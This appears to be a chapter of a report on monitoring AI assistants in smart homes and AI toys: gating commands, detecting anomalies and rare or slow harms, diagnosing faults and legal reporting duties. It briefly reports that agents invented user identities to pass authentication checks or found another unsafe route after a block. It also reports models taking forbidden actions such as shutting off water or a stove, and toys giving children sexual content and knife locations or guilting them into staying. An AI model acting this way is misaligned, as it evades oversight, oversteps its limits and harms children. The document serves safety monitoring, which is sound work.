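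Looking first would have added little risk. The models that looked took about 17 to 25 seconds to act, and the heating pan doesn't ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm. The leak releases 40 liters a minute, so a 25-second delay adds about 17 liters, well below the task's limit of 60. However, the simulation pauses while a model computes, and when ElMallah and colleagues added the recorded computing time to a replay, one leak exceeded the limit. A hub could hold back the shut-off command until the model has an image, but let it through after 30 seconds if no image arrives.

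A model can still make a bad decision after capturing an image. In one run, Astra shut off the water even after it had captured an image of a tipped watering can. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, always looked first and made no forbidden interventions in the main tests, but it never shut off the water during the real leak. Fixed rules can also fail. For example, a rule that closes the water valve whenever the leak sensor is wet would wrongly shut off the water when a watering can tips over.

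Blocking one command also doesn't stop the model from trying another. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in tests on software tasks, safeguards intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to pass authentication checks or found another unsafe route after a block. In a home, a model that can't unlock the front door might open the garage. The hub should record what the model does after each block and raise an alarm if it tries to reach the same goal again.

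One remedy is to check the whole plan before the first command. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, the system verifies it against the rules, and the plan guides the agent if the system later blocks an action. On several benchmarks of tool use, this achieved 1.7 times the average success rate of the best alternatives, with no rule violations. But a home can change after the check. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out a similar limit in RoboGuard, a safeguard for robots. RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, but it doesn't monitor the robot continuously as it acts.

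Detecting unsafe behavior after it happens can also improve the blocking rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method in which a critic reviews completed runs, adds rules against the unsafe behavior it finds, and removes rules that trigger too often. A person should approve each removal, because a rule about door locks, for example, may trigger often for a good reason.

### Asking a model whether the home looks normal

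Rules cover only the situations somebody thought of. A company could also give an LLM the device records and ask whether anything is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,400 examples, half of them anomalous. Some were snapshots of a home at one moment, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Others were sequences of events, such as a humidifier staying on while the humidity keeps falling. The researchers made the anomalies by editing normal records, some from real homes and some generated by GPT-5.

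The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The table shows the models with the highest F1 scores, plus GPT-5 for comparison. The F1 score combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Task and model | Anomalies found | Normal cases flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.3% |
| Snapshots, GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 79.0% |
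| Sequences, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 78.2% | 67.6% |
| Sequences, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 22.2% | 57.1% |

The best F1 score on sequences is less impressive than it looks, because half the examples are anomalous and a program that flagged every example would score 66.7%.

False alarms would be an even bigger problem in a real fleet, where most homes are normal. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 homes have an anomaly on a given day and GPT-5 examines one snapshot from each home. At the rates in the table, it would find 689 of the 1,000 anomalies and flag about 5,400 normal homes, so only one alarm in nine would be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a sequence from each home, would raise about 77,000 false alarms.

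The models were also poor at identifying the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues divided the number of devices a model correctly named by the number that either the model or the answer key named. If only the heater is at fault and the model names the heater, a lamp and a lock, it scores 0.33. The best average score was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. These results suggest that an LLM's assessment could help decide which homes to examine first but shouldn't trigger commands.

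### When the model changes its own input

A command that passes every check still changes the model's later input, so a comparison with the old baseline can mislead. Suppose a living room was between 16 and 20 °C on October evenings, before the household let the model control the heating. In November the model keeps the room at 21 °C. The KS statistic comparing the two months' temperatures is 1, its maximum, even though the sensor is accurate and the model is working as intended. Requests for heat also fall because the room is already warm, and an analyst might conclude that people have stopped using the assistant.

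Replacing the October baseline with November's stops the alarm, but any mistake the model made in November then counts as normal. Some mistakes also grow each time the model repeats them. For example, a resident might ask every evening for "the same as last night", and the model might copy last night's room temperature as the new target. If the radiator always leaves the room 0.4 °C below the target, a first target of 21 °C produces a room at 20.6 °C, which becomes the next evening's target. After ten more evenings, the target is 17 °C. Each command matches the request and is safe, and the thermostat carries it out.

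IoTGPT could develop a similar loop. It infers a household's preferences from past device use, including how often someone locks the windows, and may add lock commands for households that seem to value security. If the history includes IoTGPT's own lock commands, it could treat them as evidence that the residents want more locking. The device history should therefore record whether a person or the model issued each command.

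To measure the model's effect, the company can pick 1,000 homes at random and, with the residents' consent, run their heating on a fixed schedule for a week. These homes have the same weather as those the model still controls, so the difference between the two groups estimates the effect of the model's commands. If evening temperatures vary between homes with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the average for the 1,000 homes has a standard error of about 0.05 °C, and an effect of 0.2 °C would be clear. The company should ignore data from the first day or two, while the houses lose the heat added under the model's control. It also shouldn't turn off anything that residents rely on for safety.

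Simulation allows the same comparison without affecting anyone. Li and colleagues replayed real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023 in a simulated room, with and without an LLM controlling the devices. Every 30 minutes, the LLM received the current temperature, humidity and device states, which partly resulted from its earlier commands. A program checked the ten rules every minute. Conditions in the room violated four of the rules at some point without the LLM, and violated all ten more often with it. Because the weather was the same in both cases, the LLM's commands must have caused the increase.

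The size of that increase is weak evidence about current assistants, because the models were Vicuna and Llama 2, from 2023, and the researchers used them to imitate unpredictable residents. The instructions also coded an open window as 0 and a closed one as 1, while 1 meant "on" for other devices, which may have caused errors.

Testing in a single simulated house can also overstate how well a model performs. ElMallah and colleagues tested Gemma in ten more homes, using only tasks that a scripted program could complete there. Gemma succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. It did not interfere with the resident's cooking in the main house, but it turned off the stove in seven of the eight new homes used for that task.

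A company can use held-out weeks to test its simulation. If the simulation predicts that the model warms evening rooms by 1 °C but the measured effect in real homes is 0.4 °C, the simulated houses probably hold heat too well or the simulated residents open too few windows. Engineers should correct the error before using the simulation to judge a new version of the model.

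## Finding harms that are rare, slow or spread across users

Some harms get past every check on a single output, such as a hub checking each command against the home's rules or a program checking each message against a thermometer reading. A harmful output may be so rare that no reviewer reads one. Other harms build up over months of outputs that are each acceptable, or can be seen only by comparing thousands of households.

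### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs from the example fleet and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all outputs is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3/3,000. More generally, if n random outputs contain no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The fleet's harmful rate could therefore still be 1 in 1,000, or 20,000 harmful outputs a day.

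To lower the limit to 20 a day, reviewers would have to read 3 million outputs without finding a harmful one. At 20 seconds each, that is more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful output they read. If they recognize only half, the limit after reviewing 3,000 outputs doubles to 40,000 a day.

Targeted sampling draws from outputs that are more likely to be harmful, such as those that mention medicines, knives or fire. Suppose 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, or 200 a day, and a filter selects 1% of all outputs, including 160 of the 200 harmful ones. The table compares two ways to choose 3,000 outputs for review.

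| Source of the 3,000 outputs | Harmful outputs expected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 0.03 | 3% |
| Outputs the filter selected | 2.4 | 91% |

Reviewers find 80 times as many harmful outputs in the targeted sample. As with stratified sampling, though, the rate applies only to the group sampled, which here is the 200,000 outputs that the filter selects each day. If reviewers find two harmful outputs, the estimate is about 130 a day among those 200,000, with a 95% range from 16 to 480.

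That estimate doesn't cover the other 19.8 million outputs. If reviewers also read 3,000 of those and find no harm, there could still be as many as 19,800 harmful ones a day, by the rule of three. Targeted sampling is therefore a poor way to show that a harm is rare, although it works well for finding examples.

### Slow harms

A talking device can encourage emotional reliance without producing any output that a reviewer would reject. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that AI toys agreed when testers from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, told them "I think you're my best friend." One such reply is friendly, but a child might hear it every day for two years and come to rely on the toy.

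One measurable sign of reliance is how long a user keeps talking after first saying goodbye. Total hours of use are less informative, because a child who is home sick will also talk more. The company should compare each user with their own first weeks of use, because a comparison with the fleet average would miss a gradual change that affects everyone. It also has to follow up with people who stop using the device, because if the users who fared worst have left, the figures for those who remain will understate the harm.

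A sales team may also welcome a rise in use that worries a safety team. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment can lead to a paid subscription.

Misplaced trust in health advice could develop in a similar way. Suppose an assistant on a wristband explains heart-rate readings, and its reassurance is usually right. After a year, the wearer may stop checking it. The company could count how many users take a second measurement when a reading crosses the manufacturer's threshold for repeating it. If 60% do so in their first month and 35% in their twelfth, users may be trusting the assistant too much. But some may have already seen a doctor about the readings, so the company would need to ask them.

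Smart-home records also let one member of a household monitor another. "When did Emma get home?" is an ordinary question from a parent, but a controlling partner could ask it every day. Frequent questions from one account about another adult's movements are a measurable sign of this, especially if that adult has no account or has recently lost access. The company has to respond carefully, because an alert sent to the account holder would probably reach the person doing the monitoring.

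This kind of monitoring can be a selling point for toys. Curio, which makes talking stuffed toys, encourages parents to "monitor conversations, track insights," according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Curio sells toys for both four-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, and monitoring that is reasonable for the younger children may be intrusive for the older ones.

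### Harms that appear only in aggregate

Suppose doorbell cameras describe 2% of visitors with dark skin as "loitering," but only 1% of other visitors. A reviewer who watched the clips might accept every description, because standing on a porch for a minute can reasonably count as loitering. The harm is in the difference between the two rates, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 2,300 visits from each group to detect it 80% of the time.

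No household gets enough visitors to notice whether its device treats people differently by skin color. The company probably doesn't record visitors' skin color either, and doing so across all its devices would create a new privacy problem. A better approach is to pay volunteers of different appearance to walk up to test doors in the same way and wait for the same length of time.

### AI toys, 2025 to 2026

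Toys with built-in chatbots are a well-documented case of outsiders finding harmful outputs in products already on sale. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four such toys to test for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy couldn't stay online long enough to test. The others were FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, a small wheeled robot called Miko 3, and Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which has no connection to the AI model of that name.

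Adult researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, and set the user's age to 5 where the toy allowed it. Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid the mature topics or refer the user to a grown-up. Kumma was the least consistent and gave likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised asking an adult.

The researchers then held conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, went from discussing a children's cartoon to describing sexual practices in detail, and introduced explicit topics that the researcher hadn't raised. Curio's Grok stayed within its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 carried over almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations were duller but less likely to drift.

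OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." A company that reviews single outputs could easily miss this problem. Suppose 2% of a toy's conversations last more than ten minutes and 5% of those become explicit. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three of these explicit ones, while a sample of 3,000 long conversations would contain about 150. Reviewers would have to read each conversation to the end.

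Murray and colleagues also looked at how the toys responded when a researcher tried to leave. In one reply, Miko 3 said it would feel "very sad" if the user went away. Another time, when a researcher mentioned wanting to play with friends, the robot started a music video.

These tests show what the toys could output, but not how often children hear it. The toys' answers varied between attempts, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way the researchers did.

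Before PIRG published its report, OpenAI told the group that its policies require developers to keep minors safe and that it monitors activity on its services for violations. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. There is no public record of OpenAI acting before outsiders published their results, whatever its own monitoring had found.

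FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear, then suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit (Futurism, *Not Playing Around*). Kumma was soon back on sale, and AFP found that it now used a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform. When PIRG retested the bear in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy had both changed its model supplier and audited its safeguards, so the retest doesn't show which of the two stopped these responses.

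Later tests found similar problems in other toys. In December 2025, PIRG reported inappropriate conversations with Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, sold for children aged three and up (Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*). In January 2026, Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs in its toy tests inappropriate for children. The testers chose the questions, so that figure doesn't measure how often such outputs occur when children play with the toys. Miko 3 had done fairly well in PIRG's tests, but in Common Sense Media's tests, when a tester posing as a child asked for a good place to jump from, the robot suggested a roof or a window, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

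PIRG then investigated the companies that supply the models. Its March 2026 report concluded that leading AI companies do little to police the developers who pay for access (Futurism's *Model Behavior*). According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, signing up took only an email address and a credit card, and the researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes.

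Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarizes tests of seven toys that PIRG published in November 2026. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests. The GoLabs AI Panda, a newer toy, also gave explicit answers and listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The Ropet also took unexpected photos of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this.

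By then, lawmakers had begun to ban such toys. California's governor signed a law on 10 September 2026 that prohibits making or selling toys with companion chatbots until 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). Toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that the ban starts on 1 January. King's *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed a five-year ban on 24 November. It takes effect after 90 days, in late February 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026).

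*Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) argued against the California bill before it passed. Researchers know very little about how AI toys affect children, and Hinduja thinks a sales ban would leave them knowing little more in 2031. Hinduja cites Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny makes toys safer. The 2026 tests support that for Kumma, but Alilo's bunny failed again after the same scrutiny, and the panda reached the market a year after the first scandal.

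The bans also leave companies with much to monitor. Talking toys that families already own will keep working. California defines a toy as a product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16, so the law doesn't cover a kitchen speaker, even if a child talks to it every day.

### Ways to find unknown harms

PIRG's researchers knew which topics to test. Finding a harm that nobody has thought of is harder, and each available method misses certain people.

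| Method | What it finds best | What and whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Harms that an adult notices at once | Young children, guests, and people who don't connect the harm with the device |
| Grouping conversations | Common patterns that nobody was looking for | One-off harms, and people whose words appear under someone else's account |
| Incident databases | Serious failures in other companies' products | People whose harm never reached the news |
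| Field studies | Slow harms, and effects on everyone in the home | Rare harms, and households that refuse to take part |
| Outside researchers | Failures that the company didn't test for | Harms that take months to develop or depend on how real children behave |

User reports cost little to collect, but most people don't send them. If the example fleet produces 200 harmful outputs a day and one in 500 leads to a report, the company receives about one report every two and a half days, mixed in with many more complaints about Wi-Fi. People may also not know where to send a report. One attendee at Rao and colleagues' workshops was still unsure where to report a model's behavior, as opposed to a security flaw. When one resident is using the devices to monitor another, the account holder who receives the company's surveys may be the person causing the harm.

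Grouping similar conversations can reveal harms that no user reports. Software summarizes each conversation or turns it into an embedding, then groups similar ones and labels each group. Analysts look for groups that are new or growing. A toy maker might find a group labeled "where things are kept in the kitchen" and discover that a tenth of its conversations are about knives. But a harm that occurs in 20 unrelated conversations a day may never form a group, and if it did, privacy rules that exclude small groups would hide it from analysts.

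A device maker also can't rely on groups of conversations someone else has found. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of Clio, which finds patterns in conversations with an AI system, that its findings may not apply to systems with other uses and users. For example, people ask a chat service for help with essays but ask a home hub whether the back door is locked. Some harms in a home, such as a bedroom that gets colder every week, also produce no text to group.

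Incident databases collect reports of failures from many products. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run one. Rao and colleagues found that databases use different criteria, that "AI incident" has no settled definition, and that the field has no central place to report one. An attendee at their workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which includes striking failures such as a teddy bear that talks about sex but probably not an elderly man's cold bedroom. Databases also can't show how common a failure is, because they don't record how many people used the product without trouble.

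A field study follows people in their own homes. For the example fleet, researchers might visit 300 homes three times in a year and interview everyone who lives there, as well as regular visitors. This is the best way to learn that a child has stopped inviting friends over, or that one resident avoids the living room because of the camera. But it is likely to miss rare harms. If a harm affects one home in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 homes has it. Families that volunteer are probably also more comfortable with the device than average, and a controlling partner is unlikely to invite researchers in. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly called for better guidance on running such studies.

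Testing by outside researchers can be cheap. The four toys PIRG tested cost less than $500 in total, and the tests led two companies to act within days. But adults posing as children have to guess what a child would ask, and an hour of testing can't show the effects of a year of use. Outside tests are most useful for showing that a harmful output is possible. The company can then search its own records to see how often it happens.

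Children and guests are the hardest to reach because they may not have agreed to the device's use or know that it is listening. A three-year-old can't file a complaint and a babysitter has no account, but their words can still end up in the data. In PIRG's 2025 tests, for example, one toy unexpectedly joined a nearby conversation.

Age data can also miss children. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, but toys for three-year-olds appeared to run on them, so a count of OpenAI's permitted users by age would include none of these children. Common Sense Media notes that some toys labeled 13+ show children aged 3 to 8 in their advertising. A company that looked for harm among its youngest registered users would miss the young children using these toys.

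Software that identified every voice would fill this gap, but it would collect more data about people who never agreed to data collection. A better option is to let anyone report a problem without an account, by saying a fixed phrase to the device or scanning a code printed on it. Finding harms to small children requires asking their parents and watching the children play.

### Showing that the device caused the harm

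PIRG's tests didn't show that any child was harmed, and Murray and colleagues say it is too early for long-term studies of how chatbots affect children. Even when someone is harmed, the device may not be the cause.

The trace can provide strong evidence of what caused a single event. Suppose a child asks a toy where the matches are, the toy names the drawer by the fireplace, and a sensor shows that drawer opening two minutes later. The timing and location suggest that the answer led the child there. The case would be weaker if the toy had answered "ask a grown-up," or if the child had opened the same drawer that morning. Investigators need to ask what would probably have happened without the answer.

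Finding a slow harm requires comparing groups. If children who talk to a toy for two hours a day have fewer friends, the toy may have taken the place of friends, or lonely children may talk to toys more. Usage records can't show which explanation is right. Knowing whether the heavy use came before the loss of friends helps, but it could also come first in a child who was already becoming lonely.

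The best evidence would come from changing one feature in randomly chosen homes. Experimenters shouldn't add a suspected harm to children's toys, but they can remove one from some homes before others. Suppose a toy responds to goodbyes with "I'll be sad without you." With parents' consent, the company could switch 2,000 randomly chosen homes to a neutral goodbye immediately and another 2,000 three months later. If daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes across children, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about one minute. If average use were four minutes lower in the first group, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The evidence would be stronger if use in the second group also fell after its toys were changed.

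That result would show that the goodbye increased use, but not that it caused harm. To show harm, researchers would also have to find that something outside the device, such as time spent with other children, improved after the change. Parents could record this in a diary for a week before the change and a week after.

Harms such as medical emergencies are too rare for an experiment of that size to detect, so analysts must compare the number of cases with the number they would expect anyway. Suppose 100,000 people who wear a wristband would normally have 40 emergency admissions a month for heart problems. Chance alone moves that figure by about six in a typical month, so 46 admissions would be weak evidence against the wristband's assistant, while 60 would justify an urgent investigation. The expected figure has to come from similar people, because wristband buyers may be healthier than average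 or more worried about their hearts.

No single organization holds all the records needed for that comparison. The wristband maker knows what the assistant told each wearer, and hospitals know who was admitted. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments collect and connect information about how people use AI, about incidents and about wider effects, so that researchers can link use to its consequences. Researchers could ask wearers for permission to match their wristband and hospital records, then check whether people who received a reassuring message waited longer to seek help than people who had the same reading and received no message.

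## From alarm to correction and report

Suppose that one Thursday in January, residents of the example fleet reverse 6% of heating commands within five minutes, up from the usual 5%. At four heating commands per home per day, that is 4,000 more reversals than on an ordinary day. Residents complain that the assistant turns up the heating in rooms that are already warm. The alarm detects the rise in reversals but doesn't identify its cause.

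### Finding the cause

The traces and the release calendar can separate the likely causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| New hub software or model instructions | The rise starts within hours of the release, and only in homes that have it |
| One sensor firmware version | The rise follows the version from region to region |
| One region | Homes there with every firmware version have the problem, perhaps because of the weather |
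| Failing sensors | A few homes account for most of the rise, and a second thermometer disagrees with the first |
| A changed model | The nightly test prompts get different answers |
| Changed use | Residents ask for different things, and the commands match their requests |

The company has just sent firmware 2.4 to the living-room sensors in 20,000 homes. The table shows reversal rates for the North region (40,000 homes) and the South region (60,000 homes).

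| Region | Firmware 2.3 | Firmware 2.4 | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5% | 10% | 6.75% |
| South | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

The rate doubles with firmware 2.4 in both regions. The North looks worse in the last column because 35% of its homes have the new version, compared with 10% in the South. An engineer who looked only at that column might blame a cold spell in the North. Homes that install updates early may differ from the rest in other ways, so the engineer should also check the rate in the same homes a week earlier. If it was 5% then, the firmware is the most likely cause.

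Replaying stored traces can then show whether a bad reading or a bad decision caused the error. The engineer sends the model the context from 200 of the reversed commands, then sends it again with the temperature replaced by the one from the thermostat's own thermometer. If the model turns up the heating only the first time, the original reading is at fault. If it does so both times, the problem is in the model or its instructions.

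In this case the problem is the sensor's reading, although the sensor itself works. Firmware 2.4 saves battery by reporting the average of the last 30 minutes. While a room warms by 2.9 °C in 40 minutes, that average is about 1.1 °C behind the true temperature, so the model keeps adding heat. Once the room's temperature is steady, the two thermometers agree again, so comparing them at midnight would have shown nothing wrong.

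A map of the system's dependencies shortens the search. Leest and colleagues sort the information in such a map into runtime states, structural relationships and prescriptive properties. In the example home, a runtime state could be that the sensor runs firmware 2.4, a structural relationship could be that the hub passes the sensor's reading to the model, and a prescriptive property could be that a reading should be no more than a minute old. If the company changed twelve things that week and the map shows that only four of them affect heating advice, the engineer can ignore the other eight. The map also helps the engineer trace a fault along a single chain. If one of eight links between the sensor and the radiator is faulty, the engineer can find it in three steps by checking the middle of the chain first and then halving what remains.

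Few companies seem to keep such maps. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often record their monitoring decisions only in Slack conversations or personal notes. Their work is a literature survey, so it doesn't show how much time a map saves.

### Limiting the harm and repairing the fault

The company can limit the harm before it knows the cause, but a lasting repair depends on the diagnosis.

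| Response | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to fixed rules | A serious fault with an unknown cause | Residents lose the assistant's help |
| Removing a permission | A fault in one kind of command | The model can still give wrong advice aloud |
| Rollback to the previous version | A fault that arrived with a release | Old bugs and security holes come back |
| Recalibration | A sensor with a steady error | It does nothing for a delayed reading |
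| Retraining | A change in what the right output is | It is slow, and bad records teach the model bad habits |
| Recall | A physical danger that software can't remove | Many owners never respond |

A fallback is a simpler, predictable mode that takes over when the company doesn't trust the model. For heating, it could be a weekly schedule that never lets a room fall below 16 °C. Switching the heating off would be just as simple but could be dangerous in January. The fallback also has to work without the faulty part. A schedule that relied on the delayed living-room sensor would overheat the room too, so the fallback should use the thermostat's own thermometer.

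Taking away the model's permission to change the heating is less drastic. The assistant can still answer questions and suggest a temperature, but a resident has to confirm it. This suits the example fleet well on Thursday evening, when the company knows which commands are wrong but not why.

Once the engineer has traced the fault to the firmware, the obvious repair is to roll it back, but that isn't always possible. Many devices block older firmware so that an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known security hole. The company would then have to release version 2.5 with the old way of reporting temperature. If the fault came from a rented model instead, the provider might have already withdrawn the previous model.

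Retraining would be a mistake here, because a model trained on January's records might learn to allow for a delay that version 2.5 is about to remove. Retraining makes sense for concept drift, as with the new baby in the cold bedroom. A recall would make sense if, for example, a part inside the thermostat could stick and leave a heater permanently on.

### Staged release and devices that miss the fix

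Firmware 2.4 reached 20,000 homes before anyone noticed the fault. A staged release would have started with perhaps 1,000 randomly chosen homes, with a total of 4,000 heating commands a day. Residents would normally reverse about 200 of these, give or take about 14 by chance. With firmware 2.4 they would have reversed 400, so the fault would have been obvious on the first day.

A smaller fault takes longer to detect. If the rate rose only to 5.5%, there would be 20 extra reversals a day, which is hard to distinguish from chance. After a week there would be 140 extra, well above the ordinary variation of about 36 if the commands are independent. A fault that affects one home in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in any of the first 1,000 homes, however long the company waits. A heating update that passes its first stage in July has barely been tested, because homes use little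 heating in summer.

Some devices will miss the repair. If 3% of hubs are offline on the day version 2.5 comes out, 600 of the affected homes keep the faulty version. A hub that has been offline for longer may install version 2.4 when it reconnects, unless the company has withdrawn that version. Counting the updates sent therefore overstates progress, and the company should count how many hubs report running each version.

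The hub could let the model control the heating only if the hub has contacted the company within the past seven days, and otherwise use the fixed schedule. This protection has to be in place before the fault occurs. If a sensor can't accept new firmware, the company can change the hub's software to ignore the sensor's readings while the room is warming.

### Setting a new baseline

Suppose the reversal rate settles at 5.5% after the repair instead of returning to 5%. Making 5.5% the new baseline would silence the alarm. But if the company accepts another half-point rise after each of the next six releases, the rate will reach 8.5% without triggering the alarm again. The company should keep the original baseline alongside the new one and compare every later period with both.

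A new baseline is reasonable when the company can name the change that moved the figure and has separate evidence that residents are no worse off. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reports that Google's assistant can now ask which device a resident means when several match. The assistant should now ask more questions per request, and a new baseline for that figure would be fair. The baseline for commands sent to the wrong device should stay the same, because the update was meant to reduce them.

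The new baseline should leave out the days of the fault and cover at least a full week, since homes behave differently at weekends. For heating, it should also cover weather similar to that in the old baseline. The company should check how many commands residents give as well as how many they reverse. If people have stopped asking the assistant for heat, the reversal count will fall even though nothing has improved.

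### Google's fixes to Gemini for Home

Google's assistant shows how this process looks from outside a company. According to Android Authority, complaints about Google's home devices peaked in July 2025, with Reddit users describing misunderstood commands and devices that failed to respond. Google acknowledged the problems and promised an update for the fall. It then released Gemini for Home, which Android Authority criticized for adding AI features on top of faults that Google hadn't fixed.

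Anish Kattukaran, Google's product chief for home devices, presented early access as a staged release and wrote that Google wanted users to "continue giving us feedback as we work to perfect the experience." Households chose whether to join, so the first users were probably more enthusiastic and patient than the average customer.

Google addressed accidental activations in several rounds of fixes. The open-microphone feature it launched in April 2026 came with better detection of household chatter. In June, Google improved the filtering of accidental wake words, according to the changelog that Droid Life reproduced. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, adds that the assistant became better at ignoring background speech while the microphone was open.

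Yet *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in late October Google was still fixing devices that said "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had given a command. The open microphone may have contributed, but Google's published fixes don't establish that. It is also unclear whether the October fault was new or left over from June.

Work on slow responses lasted even longer. In its notes, Google promised up to 40% less delay for common commands in March and savings of up to 1.5 seconds in April. *New Google Home Updates Crank Up the Speeds* (Droid Life, 2026) describes faster timers and alarms in May, and *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (Oberoi, 2026) reports another speed increase in September. Google didn't finish rolling out its faster smart-home commands to early-access users until late November, according to Keverenge. "Up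 to" describes the best case, so the March and April figures don't show what a typical home gained. The median delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of commands would be more useful.

The October update also corrected an error that set alarm volume to zero. A check of the command alone would miss this fault, because the alarm was set for the right time. The company would have to check the volume too, or rely on users to report that the alarm was silent.

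TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* reports that when Google announced better handling of music requests and control of light color in August 2026, users objected that it was fixing the wrong things. One user still found alarms unreliable, and another had trouble with thermostat automations. A third had reset the devices four times, but the assistant still couldn't answer how long to cook a sweet potato. Other users, however, had reported no problems in April, according to TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?*

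Unstar's *Google Home After Gemini* (2026) gives a rough count of complaints about Gemini in app reviews. From April to early September, they made up 136 of 1,340 substantial complaints. Their monthly share stayed between 8% and 13%, without the spike that one bad release would cause. The most common objection, in 38 of the 136, was that Google forced or nagged people to switch. The count is weak evidence of how common any fault is, because reviewers aren't typical users and a vendor did the counting.

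Households unhappy with Gemini for Home also can't roll back to the older Google Assistant after switching, as Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns. Google therefore can't use the number of households that switch back as a simple measure of whether the new assistant is better.

The public accounts list symptoms and repairs but include little about how the problems were detected. In Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*, Kattukaran credits user feedback for a round of fixes, including one for commands that were meant for a single room but reached every device. Google has since added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to smart displays and put more diagnostic data into feedback reports. It also gave device makers a web page for monitoring connection errors.

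None of this shows how many homes each fault affected, when it began, or whether an internal alarm detected it before users did. Google may well have caught some faults automatically, particularly slow responses, which are easy to time. Uninvited activations are harder to detect, but a company could count how often a device wakes and receives no command.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Whether a company must report a fault to the authorities depends on the product and the kind of fault.

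| Rules | Connected products covered | Left out | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | High-risk systems, such as AI that controls a gas boiler's safety shut-off | Assistants used only for convenience | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software | Medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own rules | 24 hours |
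| US medical-device reporting | Products meant to diagnose or treat, such as glucose monitors | Fitness products and home hubs | 5 work days or 30 calendar days |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other devices and software. For AI in a boiler, that could include the sensor and the hub.

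These duties have little practical effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for the monitoring and incident-reporting articles. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including safety components in heat and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as gas appliances, lifts and medical devices.

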